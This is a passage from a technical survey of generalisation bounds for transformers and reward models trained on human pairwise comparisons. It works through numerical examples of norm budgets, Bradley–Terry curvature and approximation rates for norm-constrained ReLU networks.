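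Sakai and Imaizumi reduce these factors by splitting each weight matrix into two parts according to its singular values, which measure how much the matrix stretches space in perpendicular directions. The part with singular values above some threshold has low rank, so they use a cover for low-rank matrices. The remainder has a small Frobenius norm, so they use a cover based on that norm. The threshold that balances the two depends on the sum of the singular values, each raised to a power $p$ between 0 and 2. This sum is the squared Frobenius norm at $p=2$ and the rank at $p=0$. Developers can choose $p$ after training, separately for each matrix. The factor $C^d$ becomes $C^{dp/(p+2)}$, which is $C^{d/2}$ at $p=2$ and 1 at $p=0$.

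At $p=0$, and leaving out constants, the main term is

$$\sqrt{\frac{N\,\ln(nT)}{n}\sum_{\text{matrices}}\text{rank}},$$

for hidden dimension $N$ and inputs of $T$ tokens. Take 30 layers with $N=4{,}096$, three full-rank matrices per layer, 100,000 examples and 1,000 tokens. The sum of the ranks times $N$ is 1.5 billion, which is exactly the number of weights in those matrices, and the term comes to about 530. Getting it down to 0.1 would take about 5 trillion examples.

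When Sakai and Imaizumi computed the leading factors for a family of small BERT language models, the best index was $p=0$ for every matrix in every model. They attribute this partly to the attention matrices, whose rank is at most 64 in these models, and partly to the depth and width factors that come with a larger $p$. With $p=0$, the bound comes close to counting parameters, which norm bounds were supposed to replace. Sakai and Imaizumi also expect the bounds to be vacuous in absolute terms.

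Their assumptions are also restrictive. Developers must cap the spectral norms in advance, the examples must be independent, and the loss must be bounded and Lipschitz. The model has one attention head per layer and no residual connections. Layer normalisation rescales each token's vector to a standard size, but this model only shrinks vectors longer than 1. However, it produces its score from one token's final vector, as a reward model does.

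*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) includes residual connections and layer normalisation, and limits the Frobenius norm of each parameter matrix. Its bound depends on the model's dimensions and assumes that the normalisation is Lipschitz. Standard layer normalisation, which divides by the standard deviation of a vector's entries, is Lipschitz only because implementations add a small constant under the square root. If that constant is $10^{-5}$, the Lipschitz constant is about 316 before any learned scaling.

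*Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) claims a faster rate of $1/n$ for bounded inputs and targets, with limits on either the norms or the ranks of the matrices. Its general theorem bounds the excess risk by terms of order $(1+\ln\mathcal N)/n$ and $\eta$, plus the approximation error, where $\mathcal N$ is the size of a cover at scale $\eta$. Under norm limits, the paper's lemma for a single matrix puts $\ln\mathcal N$ at order $1/\eta^2$, but the norm-based theorem appears to take the logarithm a second time and uses $\ln(1/\eta^2)$. Without the second logarithm, the best $\eta$ and the resulting bound are both of order $n^{-1/3}$. For 100,000 examples, $n^{-1/3}$ is 0.02, compared with 0.003 for the usual $1/\sqrt n$ and 0.00001 for the claimed rate.

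The rank-based version avoids this problem, but it assumes a cover whose length depends on the rank and not explicitly on the width. Even rank-one matrices can send a single input to any point in an $N$-dimensional ball, so the constant in that assumption must grow with $N$. Until there is a much tighter argument for whole transformers, developers who want a usable number can freeze the language model and apply the linear or shallow bounds to the layers they train on top of it.

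## Turning the bound into a guarantee for pairwise preferences

Suppose a reward model has a frozen language model with a small trained network on top. The network has three layers with ReLUs between them and no biases. Each layer has a Frobenius norm of at most 2, so the norm budget is $K=8$. The developers scale the language model's hidden states to length 1 and collect 100,000 independent comparisons. The bound of Golowich and colleagues then puts the network's Rademacher complexity at 0.077 or less. The developers want to know how well the network's scores predict a new rater's choice, and how close those scores are to the true rewards.

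### From complexity to loss

The reward difference between the chosen and the rejected completion is $z = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)$. The Bradley–Terry loss $-\log\sigma(z)$ has slope $\sigma(z)-1$, which lies between $-1$ and 0, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. By the contraction principle, the Rademacher complexity of the losses is at most that of the differences.

The differences can match them at most twice as well as the scores can, because each difference contains two scores:

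$$\mathbb{E}\sup_r\frac1n\sum_i\epsilon_i\big[r(x_i,y_{c,i})-r(x_i,y_{r,i})\big] \le \mathbb{E}\sup_r\frac1n\sum_i\epsilon_i r(x_i,y_{c,i})+\mathbb{E}\sup_r\frac1n\sum_i(-\epsilon_i)\,r(x_i,y_{r,i}).$$

Swapping the signs of a fair coin doesn't change its distribution, so each term on the right is at most 0.077 and the complexity of the losses is at most 0.154.

The last step needs the range of the loss. With $K=8$ and inputs of length 1, every reward lies between $-8$ and $8$, so differences lie between $-16$ and $16$ and the loss ranges over an interval of length $C=16$. Replacing one comparison changes the average loss by at most $C/n$, and McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result on functions with this property, turns that into a confidence term. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every reward model in the class satisfies

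$$R(r)-\hat R_n(r)\;\le\;2\times0.154+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}\;\approx\;0.31+0.06=0.37$$

for $\delta=5\%$. The unit is the nat, the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.

A training loss of 0.30 would therefore guarantee a population loss of at most 0.67, barely better than the 0.69 from guessing. If raters agree 90% of the time, no model can have a population loss below 0.33, so even a perfect model would not be guaranteed a loss below 0.69. With a million comparisons, the gap falls to 0.12 and the guarantee becomes informative.

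*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves the same chain of inequalities for a general reward model, but does not evaluate the complexity. Its theorem bounds the estimation error by four times the complexity of the differences plus a confidence term. Here that bound is 0.75. Because the best function in the class does not depend on the sample, Hoeffding's inequality alone covers it, which lowers the bound to 0.45.

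Converting the loss into a ranking error weakens the guarantee further. Any pair the network misorders has a loss of at least 0.69, so the share of misordered pairs is at most the population loss divided by 0.69. Even with a training loss of zero, the bound would guarantee only that the network misorders at most 53% of new pairs.

A ramp loss gives a much better result. It is 1 for a pair that the network puts in the wrong order, 0 for a pair that it orders correctly by a margin of at least $\theta$, and linear in between, so its Lipschitz constant is $1/\theta$. The same steps show that the share of misordered new pairs is at most the share of training pairs that fall short of the margin, plus $4\times0.077/\theta$ and a confidence term of 0.004. With $\theta=2$, the last two terms add about 16 percentage points, so if 10% of the training pairs fall short of the margin, the network misorders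 at most about 26% of new pairs. Developers have to fix $\theta$ before seeing the data. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses a ramp loss in this way for a linear model with bounded weights, and lets the margin differ between pairs.

For a linear head, we can often avoid the factor of 2 for the differences. The reward difference is $w\cdot(h_c-h_r)$, where $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the two hidden states, so the bound depends on the distance between them. If they have length 1 but are only 0.5 apart, the complexity of the differences is at most $0.5M/\sqrt n$, a quarter of the general figure. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) also applies contraction to a linear function with bounded weights.

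### From loss to rewards

Policies are trained on the rewards themselves, so a reward model also needs accurate rewards, and a low loss is weak evidence of those when the differences are large. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters exactly, with a true difference $z^*$, and the network has learned $z$. The expected loss is lowest at $z=z^*$, where its slope is zero. A Taylor expansion then gives

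$$\text{excess loss}=\frac{\gamma(\zeta)}{2}(z-z^*)^2,\qquad \gamma(\zeta)=\sigma(\zeta)\big(1-\sigma(\zeta)\big)=\frac{1}{2+e^{\zeta}+e^{-\zeta}},$$

for some $\zeta$ between $z$ and $z^*$. The quantity $\gamma$ is the curvature of the loss. It is 0.25 at a difference of 0, about 0.105 at 2, and 0.00034 at 8, some 300 times smaller than at 2.

A rater's choices reveal little about the size of a large reward difference. If the true difference is 8, raters prefer the better completion 99.97% of the time. A network that has learned a difference of 16 predicts 99.99999%. Its error is 8, but its excess loss is only about 0.0024. When the true difference is 0, an error of just 0.14 produces the same excess loss.

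If all true and learned differences are at most $Z$ in size, the mean squared error of the learned differences is at most twice the excess loss divided by $\gamma(Z)$. For an excess loss of 0.01, the root-mean-square error is therefore at most 0.44 when $Z=2$ and at most 7.7 when $Z=8$. The next table combines this bound with the estimation error bound for the three-layer network, assuming that the true reward function is in the class.

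| Norm budget $K$ | Largest difference | Gap between training and population loss | Curvature at the largest difference | Bound on error in differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.105 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.09 | 0.018 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.18 | 0.00034 | 36 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.37 | 0.00000011 | 2,800 |

A network that always outputs zero has an error no larger than the figure in the second column, so the guarantee is vacuous in the last two rows. Increasing $K$ from 1 to 8 multiplies the gap in loss by eight and the bound on the reward error by almost three thousand. Capping the range of rewards therefore limits complexity and also keeps the loss curved enough for the data to determine the rewards.

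Capping differences at 2 also prevents the model from predicting a preference stronger than 88%. If raters agree 99% of the time on a pair, the best capped prediction has an excess loss of 0.09, which more data will not reduce.

These bounds assume the worst curvature for every pair. Developers can improve on this worst case by choosing which pairs to compare. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) uses a risk bound for deep Bradley–Terry networks to recommend comparing completions whose rewards are relatively close.

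### A guarantee for deep reward models

*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete theorem for deep networks. It bounds the regret, which is the average true reward lost by always picking the completion with the highest learned reward. The theorem assumes that every prompt has the same finite set of completions. A prompt is a point in a $d$-dimensional cube, and each completion's true reward is a bounded function of the prompt with Hölder smoothness $\alpha$. The comparison model includes Bradley–Terry as a special case and also allows ties.

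Their proof also derives a bound on reward error from excess loss. The bound on the squared reward error is proportional to the largest loss divided by the smallest curvature. For Bradley–Terry, this ratio is about 20 when reward differences are at most 2 and about 24,000 when they are at most 8. The proof also requires the learned reward to stay within a known range, which a norm budget would ensure.

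Accurate differences still leave the rewards undetermined if some completions are rarely compared. Luo and colleagues treat the completions as points in a graph and weight the line between two points by the share of comparisons between them. The second-smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_2$ of the graph's Laplacian measures how well connected the graph is, and the error bound is proportional to $1/\lambda_2$. In one of their examples, raters compare three completions with each other many times but compare a fourth only once. $1/\lambda_2$ then grows in proportion to $n$, because the fourth score still depends on a single choice.

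This condition is hard to transfer to language models. With $A$ possible completions, $\lambda_2$ is at most $2/(A-1)$, a value reached by comparing all pairs equally often. For 1,001 completions, $1/\lambda_2$ is at least 500, and a language model has far more possible completions. The proof also bounds complexity as though each completion had its own network, whereas a real reward model uses one network for all of them, which lets it score text that no rater has seen.

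To bound regret in terms of reward error, let $E$ be the mean squared reward error and choose a threshold $\eta$. On prompts where the total reward error is at most $\eta$, a wrong pick loses at most $\eta$ in reward. On the remaining prompts it may lose the full range of the reward, but by Markov's inequality the share of such prompts is at most about $E/\eta^2$. The two contributions balance at $\eta=E^{1/3}$, so the regret is at most of order $E^{1/3}$.

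Luo and colleagues improve this exponent with a margin condition, which requires raters to have clear preferences. Under this condition, the best completion beats an alternative with probability less than $\tfrac12+t$ on at most a share $c\,t^{\mu/(1-\mu)}$ of prompts, where $\mu$ is between 0 and 1 and is larger when preferences are clearer. (They write $\alpha$ for this parameter and $\beta$ for smoothness.) With $\mu=0.5$ and $c=2$, at most 20% of prompts can have a best completion that beats an alternative less than 60% of the time. When the total reward error is at most $\eta$, a wrong pick is possible only if the rewards of the best two completions are within $\eta$ of each other, and the condition makes such prompts rare. The regret is then of order $E^{1/(3-2\mu)}$. Leaving out constants, an $E$ of 0.001 gives a regret of 0.1 without the condition, 0.03 with $\mu=0.5$, and close to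 0.001 as $\mu$ approaches 1.

Comparing completions of similar quality helps to estimate how large the differences between them are. This advice is compatible with the benefit of clear preferences, which is that a policy can pick the best completion without knowing the size of those differences. For language models the margin condition is doubtful anyway, because a paraphrase of the best completion is usually about as good as the original. Picking the paraphrase barely lowers quality, but the near-tie violates the margin condition, which the faster rate depends on.

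Put together, and leaving out logarithms, the regret after $N$ comparisons is of order

$$N^{-\frac{\alpha}{(d+2\alpha)(3-2\mu)}}.$$

With $d=10$ and $\alpha=1$, halving this expression takes $2^{36}$ (about 69 billion) times as many comparisons when $\mu$ is near 0, and 4,096 times as many when $\mu$ is near 1. A language model's hidden state has thousands of dimensions, which makes the rate too slow to be useful unless the reward has some simpler structure.

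Luo and colleagues measure capacity by width, depth and number of parameters. Their proof restricts every weight to between $-1$ and $1$, but this is very different from a norm budget, since a layer of width 1,000 could still have a Frobenius norm of 1,000. The theorem also fixes the size of the network. For 10 inputs, 16,384 comparisons and $\alpha$ just below 1, the network must have a width of 1,140 and a depth of about 11,000, which amounts to about 14 billion weights.

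Luo and colleagues used far smaller networks in their experiments. They simulated prompts with 10 coordinates and two possible completions, and used a sine-shaped true reward. They trained networks with widths from 4 to 4,096 and depths from 3 to 13 on 16,384 comparisons, repeating each configuration 50 times. Regret fell as the networks grew, stayed low over a broad range of sizes, and rose for the largest. Two other reward functions gave the same pattern. This fits a trade-off between approximation and estimation error, but the larger networks may have had larger norms, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

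A second experiment kept the network at depth 4 and width 64 and varied the share of ambiguous comparisons from 10% to 80%. Each ambiguous comparison had a preference probability drawn at random between 0.4 and 0.6. Regret rose and became more variable as the share increased. The result supports collecting clear labels but does not test the predicted exponent.

### Linear rewards

For linear rewards, the norm of the weights enters the theorems directly. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume a true reward $w^*\cdot h(x,y)$ with $\|w^*\|\le M$, known features of length at most $B$, and Bradley–Terry choices. They show that the maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat w$ satisfies, up to a constant and a small regularisation term,

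$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big((\hat w-w^*)\cdot(h_{c,i}-h_{r,i})\big)^2}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2n}},\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{MB}+e^{-MB}}.$$

The left side is the root-mean-square error of the reward differences on the training pairs. The norm bound appears only through the curvature $\gamma$. Raising $MB$ from 2 to 8 makes $\gamma$ about 313 times smaller, so the same guarantee needs about 98,000 times as many comparisons. Even that number may be too low, because two rewards between $-MB$ and $MB$ can differ by $2MB$, which Zhu and colleagues use in a later theorem on rankings.

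Their bound also depends on the number of features $d$, unlike the norm-based bound for linear functions. Which bound is smaller depends on $d$ and $n$. With 100,000 comparisons, $M=B=1$, and a curvature of 0.105 in both bounds, the norm-based bound on the error is about 0.75 for any $d$. Their bound, leaving out its constant, is about 0.3 for 100 features and 1.9 for 4,096. Counting parameters can therefore give a better guarantee than a norm bound when the head is small, and a worse one when it is wide.

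When developers split a rater's ranking into pairs, the resulting comparisons are correlated. In their theorem on rankings, Zhu and colleagues prove that the estimate from these pairs still converges, with $n$ counting rankings instead of pairs. They also show that fitting the whole ranking at once uses the data more efficiently in large samples.

A reward estimate can be accurate on the training pairs and still lead to a bad policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which picking the action with the highest estimated reward falls short of the best policy's reward by at least 0.1 on average, however large the number of comparisons $n$. In the same problem, the shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ for a pessimistic policy, which lowers the estimated reward of actions that the data covers poorly. The first policy fails because it can choose actions that the comparisons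 rarely cover, and a norm bound does not correct for this.

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) removes the explicit dependence on $d$ using algorithmic stability. An algorithm is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the performance of what it learns. Stability implies a small generalisation gap without requiring a bound over a whole class. The paper again assumes a linear reward with bounded weights and features, and studies a policy that maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. After training on $n$ prompts, the policy falls short of the optimum by order $1/\sqrt n$, ignoring logarithms.

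The main assumption is that the training data nearly span the feature space, meaning that every feature vector lies within a distance of order $1/n$ of the subspace that the training prompts cover. The constant in the bound depends on the ratio of the largest to the smallest positive eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix, so the dimension may still matter indirectly. The $1/\sqrt n$ rate also requires $n^2$ steps of gradient ascent, or $n^4$ steps of the stochastic version, which is $10^{20}$ steps for 100,000 prompts.

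More importantly for reward models, Li and colleagues assume that the true rewards are available during training, so they don't have to be inferred from noisy choices. With enough well-spread prompts, the optimum on the training set is exactly the true parameter. The theorem therefore covers how the policy generalises to new prompts, and gives no guarantee for a reward model learned from comparisons.

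### The missing theorem

No published theorem appears to bound the reward error of a deep reward model, trained on human comparisons, in terms of the norms of its weight matrices. Several results come close. *Sample Complexity of Preference-Based Nonparametric Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Networks* (2023) studies deep ReLU networks trained on human preferences, two years before Luo and colleagues. Its network class limits the size of the weights and the output, but it also limits the network's dimensions. *Learning Deep Tree-based Retriever for Efficient Recommendation* (2024) has a true norm-based bound for a deep "preference model", but that model recommends items to users and does not learn from pairwise comparisons by raters.

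*LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) bounds the loss of a reward model that learns partly from comparisons labelled by an earlier version of itself. Like the off-policy theorem, the bound leaves the Rademacher complexity unevaluated, so developers could insert a norm bound. It also adds the share of wrong labels times the largest possible loss. If 5% of the labels are wrong and the scores of the two options can differ by up to 16, this term is 0.8 nats, which is more than the loss from guessing. If the scores can differ by at most 2, it is 0.11 nats.

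The estimation half of the missing theorem is easy to assemble for a small ReLU network on frozen features, as the figure of 0.37 illustrates. The approximation half is harder, because a full theorem would have to establish how large a norm budget the true reward function requires and show that this budget is small enough for the curvature to be useful. Huang and colleagues study the first question for smooth compositional functions, but a budget large enough to approximate the reward may also allow reward differences so large that comparisons carry almost no information.

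## Setting the size of the norm budget

With 100,000 comparisons, a norm budget of 8 was already too large to give a useful guarantee on the three-layer network's rewards. But if the budget is too small, the network cannot represent the true rewards. Choosing a budget therefore requires knowing how quickly approximation error falls as the budget $K$ grows. Theorems bound this rate for targets of known smoothness, but their constants and exponents are so pessimistic that developers are better off choosing $K$ with held-out data.

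### Balancing the two errors

Suppose that the best network within budget $K$ has an approximation error of $aK^{-\gamma}$, where $a$ is a constant and the exponent $\gamma$ depends on the target function. (This $\gamma$ has nothing to do with the curvature of the Bradley–Terry loss.) By the peeling argument, the estimation error is at most $bK/\sqrt n$ for another constant $b$. The sum of the two is smallest where its derivative is zero:

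$$-a\gamma K^{-\gamma-1}+\frac{b}{\sqrt n}=0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad K=\left(\frac{a\gamma\sqrt n}{b}\right)^{1/(\gamma+1)}\asymp n^{\frac{1}{2(\gamma+1)}}.$$

The symbol $\asymp$ means "equal up to a constant factor". At this budget, both errors are of order $n^{-\gamma/(2(\gamma+1))}$. If $\gamma=1$, the budget grows as $n^{1/4}$ and halving the error takes 16 times as many examples. Since $\gamma/(2(\gamma+1))$ is below $1/2$ for every $\gamma$, halving the error always takes more than 4 times as many examples.

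The constant factor matters a lot when $\gamma$ is small. Suppose $a=b=1$, there are 100,000 examples, and $\gamma=2/89$, a value that comes up below. The formula $n^{1/(2(\gamma+1))}$ gives $K=279$ and a total error of 1.76. The minimum total error is 0.98, at $K=6.8$, and $K=1$ gives 1.00. When approximation error falls this slowly, a large budget adds estimation error for very little gain.

### What a budget can approximate

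Huang and colleagues prove approximation rates for the product of Frobenius norms, in the version that includes biases. Their first theorem covers functions of $d$ inputs between 0 and 1 with Hölder smoothness $\alpha=r+\beta$, where $r$ is a whole number and $0<\beta\le1$. The function has $r$ derivatives, and the last of them changes by at most a constant times the distance to the power $\beta$. For every $K\ge1$, there is a ReLU network with $D=2\lceil\log_2(d+r)\rceil+2$ hidden layers and a product norm of at most $K$ whose largest error is at most a constant times

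$$K^{-\frac{2\alpha}{2+d(D+1)}}.$$

The width must exceed a certain power of $K$ but has no upper limit, so the theorem covers networks with far more weights than examples.

The proof starts with a network that approximately squares a number. For $x$ between 0 and 1, $x^2=\int_0^1 2\phi(x-b)\,db$, where $\phi$ is the ReLU. Replacing the integral with an average over $k$ evenly spaced values of $b$ gives a network with one hidden layer of $k$ units and an error of at most $1/(2k^2)$. As $k$ grows, the first layer's norm grows like $\sqrt k$ and the second's shrinks like $1/\sqrt k$, so their product never exceeds 3.

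This construction follows Jiao, Wang and Yang (2022), in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained neural networks with applications to regression*, who use the largest row sum in place of the Frobenius norm. They compare it with an older construction by Yarotsky that uses depth instead of width. A hundred units in one layer approximate the square to within 0.00005 with a norm of 3. Yarotsky's network achieves similar accuracy with 14 hidden layers of at most 15 units, but the bound they give for its norm is 116. The wide network is therefore the better choice under a norm budget, even though the deep one is better by weight count.

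Squares can be combined into products, because $xy=2\big[(\tfrac{x+y}{2})^2-(\tfrac x2)^2-(\tfrac y2)^2\big]$, and products into polynomials. The proof then lays a grid with $N+1$ points along each input and approximates the target near each grid point by a Taylor polynomial, with an error of order $N^{-\alpha}$. This takes about $N^d$ small networks in parallel. Combining them multiplies the Frobenius norm of each of the $D+1$ layers by the square root of their number, $N^{d/2}$. The polynomials' local weights, which have slope $N$, add another factor of $N$. $K$ is therefore of order $N^{1+d(D+1)/2}$, which gives the exponent in the theorem.

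The constants are also very large. With 16 inputs and $\alpha=1$, a constant function already has an error of at most 0.5. Guaranteeing an error of 0.25 requires a grid with $N=4$, even after removing an unnecessary factor of $2^{16}$ from the proof's error bound. For that grid, the proof's bound on the product norm is about $10^{90}$.

### Functions built from small parts

The second theorem of Huang and colleagues covers sparse compositional functions. The parts of such a function form a directed acyclic graph, in which each part takes inputs only from the level below. The simplest example is a binary tree. With 16 inputs, eight parts each take two inputs, four parts each combine two of the eight results, and two more levels produce a single number. The tree has 15 parts and $L=4$ levels. A score from a rubric with 16 criteria would have this form if raters merged the criteria in pairs.

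For a graph with $L$ levels, the theorem uses a network with $D=2L\max\lceil\log_2(d_{\text{in}}+r)\rceil+2L$ hidden layers, where $d_{\text{in}}$ is the number of inputs to a part. The largest error is at most a constant times

$$K^{-\frac{2\alpha^*}{2L+(D+L)d_{\text{in}}}}$$

for the worst part on the path through the graph that dominates the error. The dimension that matters is now the number of inputs to each part, which is 2 for the tree, instead of the total of 16.

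The effective smoothness $\alpha^*$ of a part is its own smoothness multiplied by $\min(\alpha,1)$ for every later part on the path. Rough parts at the top of the graph therefore amplify errors from lower parts, because a function with smoothness $1/2$ can turn an input error of 0.01 into an output error of 0.1. If all four levels of the tree have smoothness $1/2$, the effective smoothness of the first level is $1/16$.

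The theorem also covers multi-index models, which project the input onto $s$ directions and then apply a smooth function. A reward that depended smoothly on only two directions in a language model's hidden state would be an example with $s=2$. With $\alpha=1$, halving the resulting error bound requires $2^{16}$ (about 66,000) times as many examples, ignoring constants, whether the hidden state has a hundred dimensions or ten thousand.

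### The excess-risk theorem

The third theorem adds the estimation error. It assumes squared loss, independent examples, inputs of length at most 1, and labels between $-1$ and $1$. The learned function is the network with the lowest training risk within the budget, after clipping its output to the range from $-1$ to $1$. Squaring the approximation error gives $\gamma=4\alpha^*/(2L+(D+L)d_{\text{in}})$. The balance above then gives an excess risk of order

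$$n^{-\frac{2\alpha^*}{2L+(D+L)d_{\text{in}}+4\alpha^*}}.$$

The network's connections do not need to match the graph, because the theorem covers a search over all networks within the budget. But the prescribed budget depends on the graph's levels and on each part's smoothness and number of inputs, and nobody knows these for a preference or a monitored property.

Even when $\alpha$ and the compositional structure are known, the bound is vacuous at realistic sample sizes. For 16 inputs, $\alpha=1$ and no compositional structure, the prescribed budget $K$ for 100,000 examples is 279 up to a constant. With the constants from the proof, the estimation term alone is about 67, while the excess risk cannot exceed 4. Reducing that term to 0.1 would require a budget of about 0.4, but the approximation theorem applies only when $K\ge1$.

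Clipping is more useful for reward models than the rate itself. It lets developers limit reward differences without lowering the norm budget, which keeps the Bradley–Terry loss curved. The estimation bound still holds because clipping has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Suppose the true rewards lie between $-1$ and $1$, and developers clip the three-layer network's output to that range. With 100,000 comparisons and $K=8$, the bound on the root-mean-square error of reward differences falls from 2,800 to 2.5. With $K=4$ it falls from 36 to 1.8, slightly better than the bound of 2 for a network with constant output. However, clipping ties all completions that the network scores above $1$ with each other, and does the same to those it scores below $-1$.

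Huang and colleagues state that neither half of their argument is known to be sharp, and they leave matching lower bounds as an open problem. Theories based on parameter counts achieve faster rates by using refined complexity measures, but the paper says that doing so for deep norm-limited networks remains largely open.

### Sixteen inputs, four theories

The gap is easiest to see in a single case, with 16 inputs and $\alpha=1$. For a general target there is one level, so $D=2\times4+2=10$ and the exponent of the excess risk is

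$$\frac{2}{2+11\times16+4}=\frac{2}{182}=\frac1{91}.$$

Halving $n^{-1/91}$ takes $2^{91}$ times as many examples, which is about $2.5\times10^{27}$. For the binary tree, $L=4$, $d_{\text{in}}=2$ and $D=16$, so the exponent is $2/(8+40+4)=1/26$. Halving $n^{-1/26}$ takes $2^{26}$ times as many examples, or about 67 million.

The classical minimax rate, the best that any method can guarantee for every target with the stated smoothness, is $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$. Here it is $n^{-1/9}$, so halving the error bound takes $2^9=512$ times as many examples. For the tree, theories based on parameter counts replace $d$ with $d_{\text{in}}$, which gives $n^{-1/2}$ up to logarithmic factors, so halving the bound takes about 4 times as many examples.

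The minimax figure reflects the difficulty of the problem itself, since no method can learn every Lipschitz function of 16 inputs faster. The figure of $2^{91}$ comes from one construction, and changing the norm improves it. Running networks side by side does not raise the largest row sum of a hidden layer, so the $N^d$ pieces increase the norm only at the output layer. Jiao and colleagues therefore obtain an approximation error of order $K^{-\alpha/(d+1)}$, or $K^{-1/17}$ here, compared with $K^{-1/89}$ for Frobenius norms. Balancing the square of this error against the row-sum estimation bound gives a bound of order $n^{-1/19}$, so halving it takes $2^{19}$ times as many examples.

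They also prove a lower bound. When $d>2\alpha$, the worst-case error for networks with $L$ hidden layers is at least of order $(K\sqrt L)^{-2\alpha/(d-2\alpha)}$. In simplified form, the argument places $N^d$ bumps of height about $N^{-\alpha}$ on a grid. Hölder functions can give these bumps any pattern of signs, so they can achieve a correlation of about $N^{-\alpha}$ with random signs at the grid points. Networks within the budget can achieve only about $K\sqrt L/N^{d/2}$, because their Rademacher complexity is limited. When the first correlation is much larger than the second, at least one of these functions is far from every network in the class, and choosing the largest such height gives the bound. The same reasoning applies to Frobenius norms, whose estimation bound has the same form.

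For 16 inputs and a fixed depth, the lower bound on approximation error is $K^{-1/7}$. If networks could reach it, the simple balance would give $n^{-1/9}$, which is the minimax rate. So for a general target, the $2^{91}$ result is weak only because of its approximation bound.

Shallow networks come much closer. *Nonparametric Regression Using Over-parameterized Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* (Yang and Zhou, 2023) studies networks with one hidden layer and limits the sum over hidden units of $|a_i|\,\|w_i\|$, where $w_i$ contains unit $i$'s input weights and bias, and $a_i$ is its output weight. This sum stays at 2 in the earlier example, where rescaling one unit raised the product norm from 2 to 10.1. It also never exceeds the product of the two layers' Frobenius norms.

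For $\alpha<(d+3)/2$ and a wide enough network, their approximation error at budget $M$ is of order $M^{-2\alpha/(d+3-2\alpha)}$. With 16 inputs and $\alpha=1$, this is $M^{-2/17}$, and the simple balance gives $n^{-2/21}$. They improve the latter to the minimax rate of $n^{-1/9}$, up to a logarithm, with local Rademacher complexity. This measures how well functions of size at most $\delta$ on the sample can match noise. In the proof, $\delta$ stands for the distance between the learned network and a good approximation. Leaving out logarithms, the local complexity is of order $\delta^{3/(d+3)}M^{d/(d+3)}/\sqrt n$. In 16 dimensions, shrinking $\delta$ from 1 to 0.1 reduces it by only 30%, and localisation helps less as the dimension grows.

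A deeper network can contain a shallow one by passing the shallow network's output through the remaining layers. This multiplies the norm by a constant that depends only on depth and is a few hundred at depth 10. The deep networks in the $2^{91}$ result therefore also achieve the approximation rate of $K^{-2/17}$, and the simple balance reduces $2^{91}$ to $2^{10.5}$, about 1,400. Using shallow networks for the parts of the tree likewise reduces $2^{26}$ to $2^8$. Neither paper states these combinations, but they need only results that the two papers prove or cite.

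| Result | What it limits | Data to halve the bound, general target | Binary tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Product of Frobenius norms | $2^{91}$ | $2^{26}$ |
| Jiao and colleagues, with the simple balance | Product of largest row sums | $2^{19}$ | – |
| Yang and Zhou | Sum over hidden units | $2^9$ | – |
| Classical rates | Number of weights | $2^9$ | 4 |

All these figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they give the slope of each bound, not the number of examples a network needs. A trained network may learn a particular target much faster than the worst target in the class. It may also learn more slowly than the bound if training does not reach the lowest training risk within the norm budget.

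For very smooth targets, the best budget hardly depends on $n$. Yang and Zhou report that when the smoothness $\alpha$ exceeds $(d+3)/2$, where $d$ is the input dimension, an infinitely wide network with a fixed budget can represent every function in the class exactly. This threshold is 9.5 for 16 inputs and 2,049.5 for a hidden state of 4,096 dimensions.

Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis (2025), in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks*, extend the row-sum bounds to other activations whose slope stays between 0 and 1. The hyperbolic tangent qualifies, but GELU does not, since its slope ranges from about $-0.13$ to $1.13$. Some of their proofs are less secure than those of Jiao and colleagues. They treat the product norm as the network's Lipschitz constant, and check only that constant to show that a combined network is within budget. But the product is only an upper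 bound on the Lipschitz constant. For example, $|x|$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but Jiao and colleagues cite a result that no ReLU network with a row-sum budget below 2 can represent it. Jiao and colleagues prove nearly the same rules for combining networks without relying on the Lipschitz check, so the extended rates may still hold.

If a reward falls at the same rate when an answer is too short and when it is too long, as in the example of $|x|$, the network may need twice the budget estimated from the slope alone.

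### Is every computable function sparse compositional?

Huang and colleagues say that their results apply broadly because every function that a Turing machine can compute efficiently has a sparse compositional representation. They take this claim from Poggio and Fraser and from Danhofer and colleagues. The basic reason is that a circuit can reproduce any computation that takes a reasonable number of steps. Each gate reads two bits, so the function is a composition of parts with two inputs each. If a program can compute a rater's preferences, they have this form.

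This settles only one of the three quantities in the theorem, the number of inputs to each part. The number of levels can be as large as the number of steps the computation must take in sequence. With two inputs per part and $\alpha=1$, the exponent of the excess risk is $1/(6L+2)$, so each extra level multiplies by 64 the number of examples needed to halve the bound. For a circuit with 100 levels, halving the bound takes $2^{602}$ times as many examples.

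The other difficulty is smoothness, because a gate is defined only on zeros and ones, while the theorem needs a function that also covers the values in between. Simple formulas can extend a gate to those values. For example, $x+y-2xy$ equals 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. But near $(0,0)$ it turns an error of 0.01 in both inputs into an error of nearly 0.02. If every level can double the error, 30 levels can multiply it by a billion. Developers could insert steep clipping functions that push each intermediate value back towards 0 or 1, but a clipping function with a slope of 2 at every level would multiply the product norm by at least a billion.

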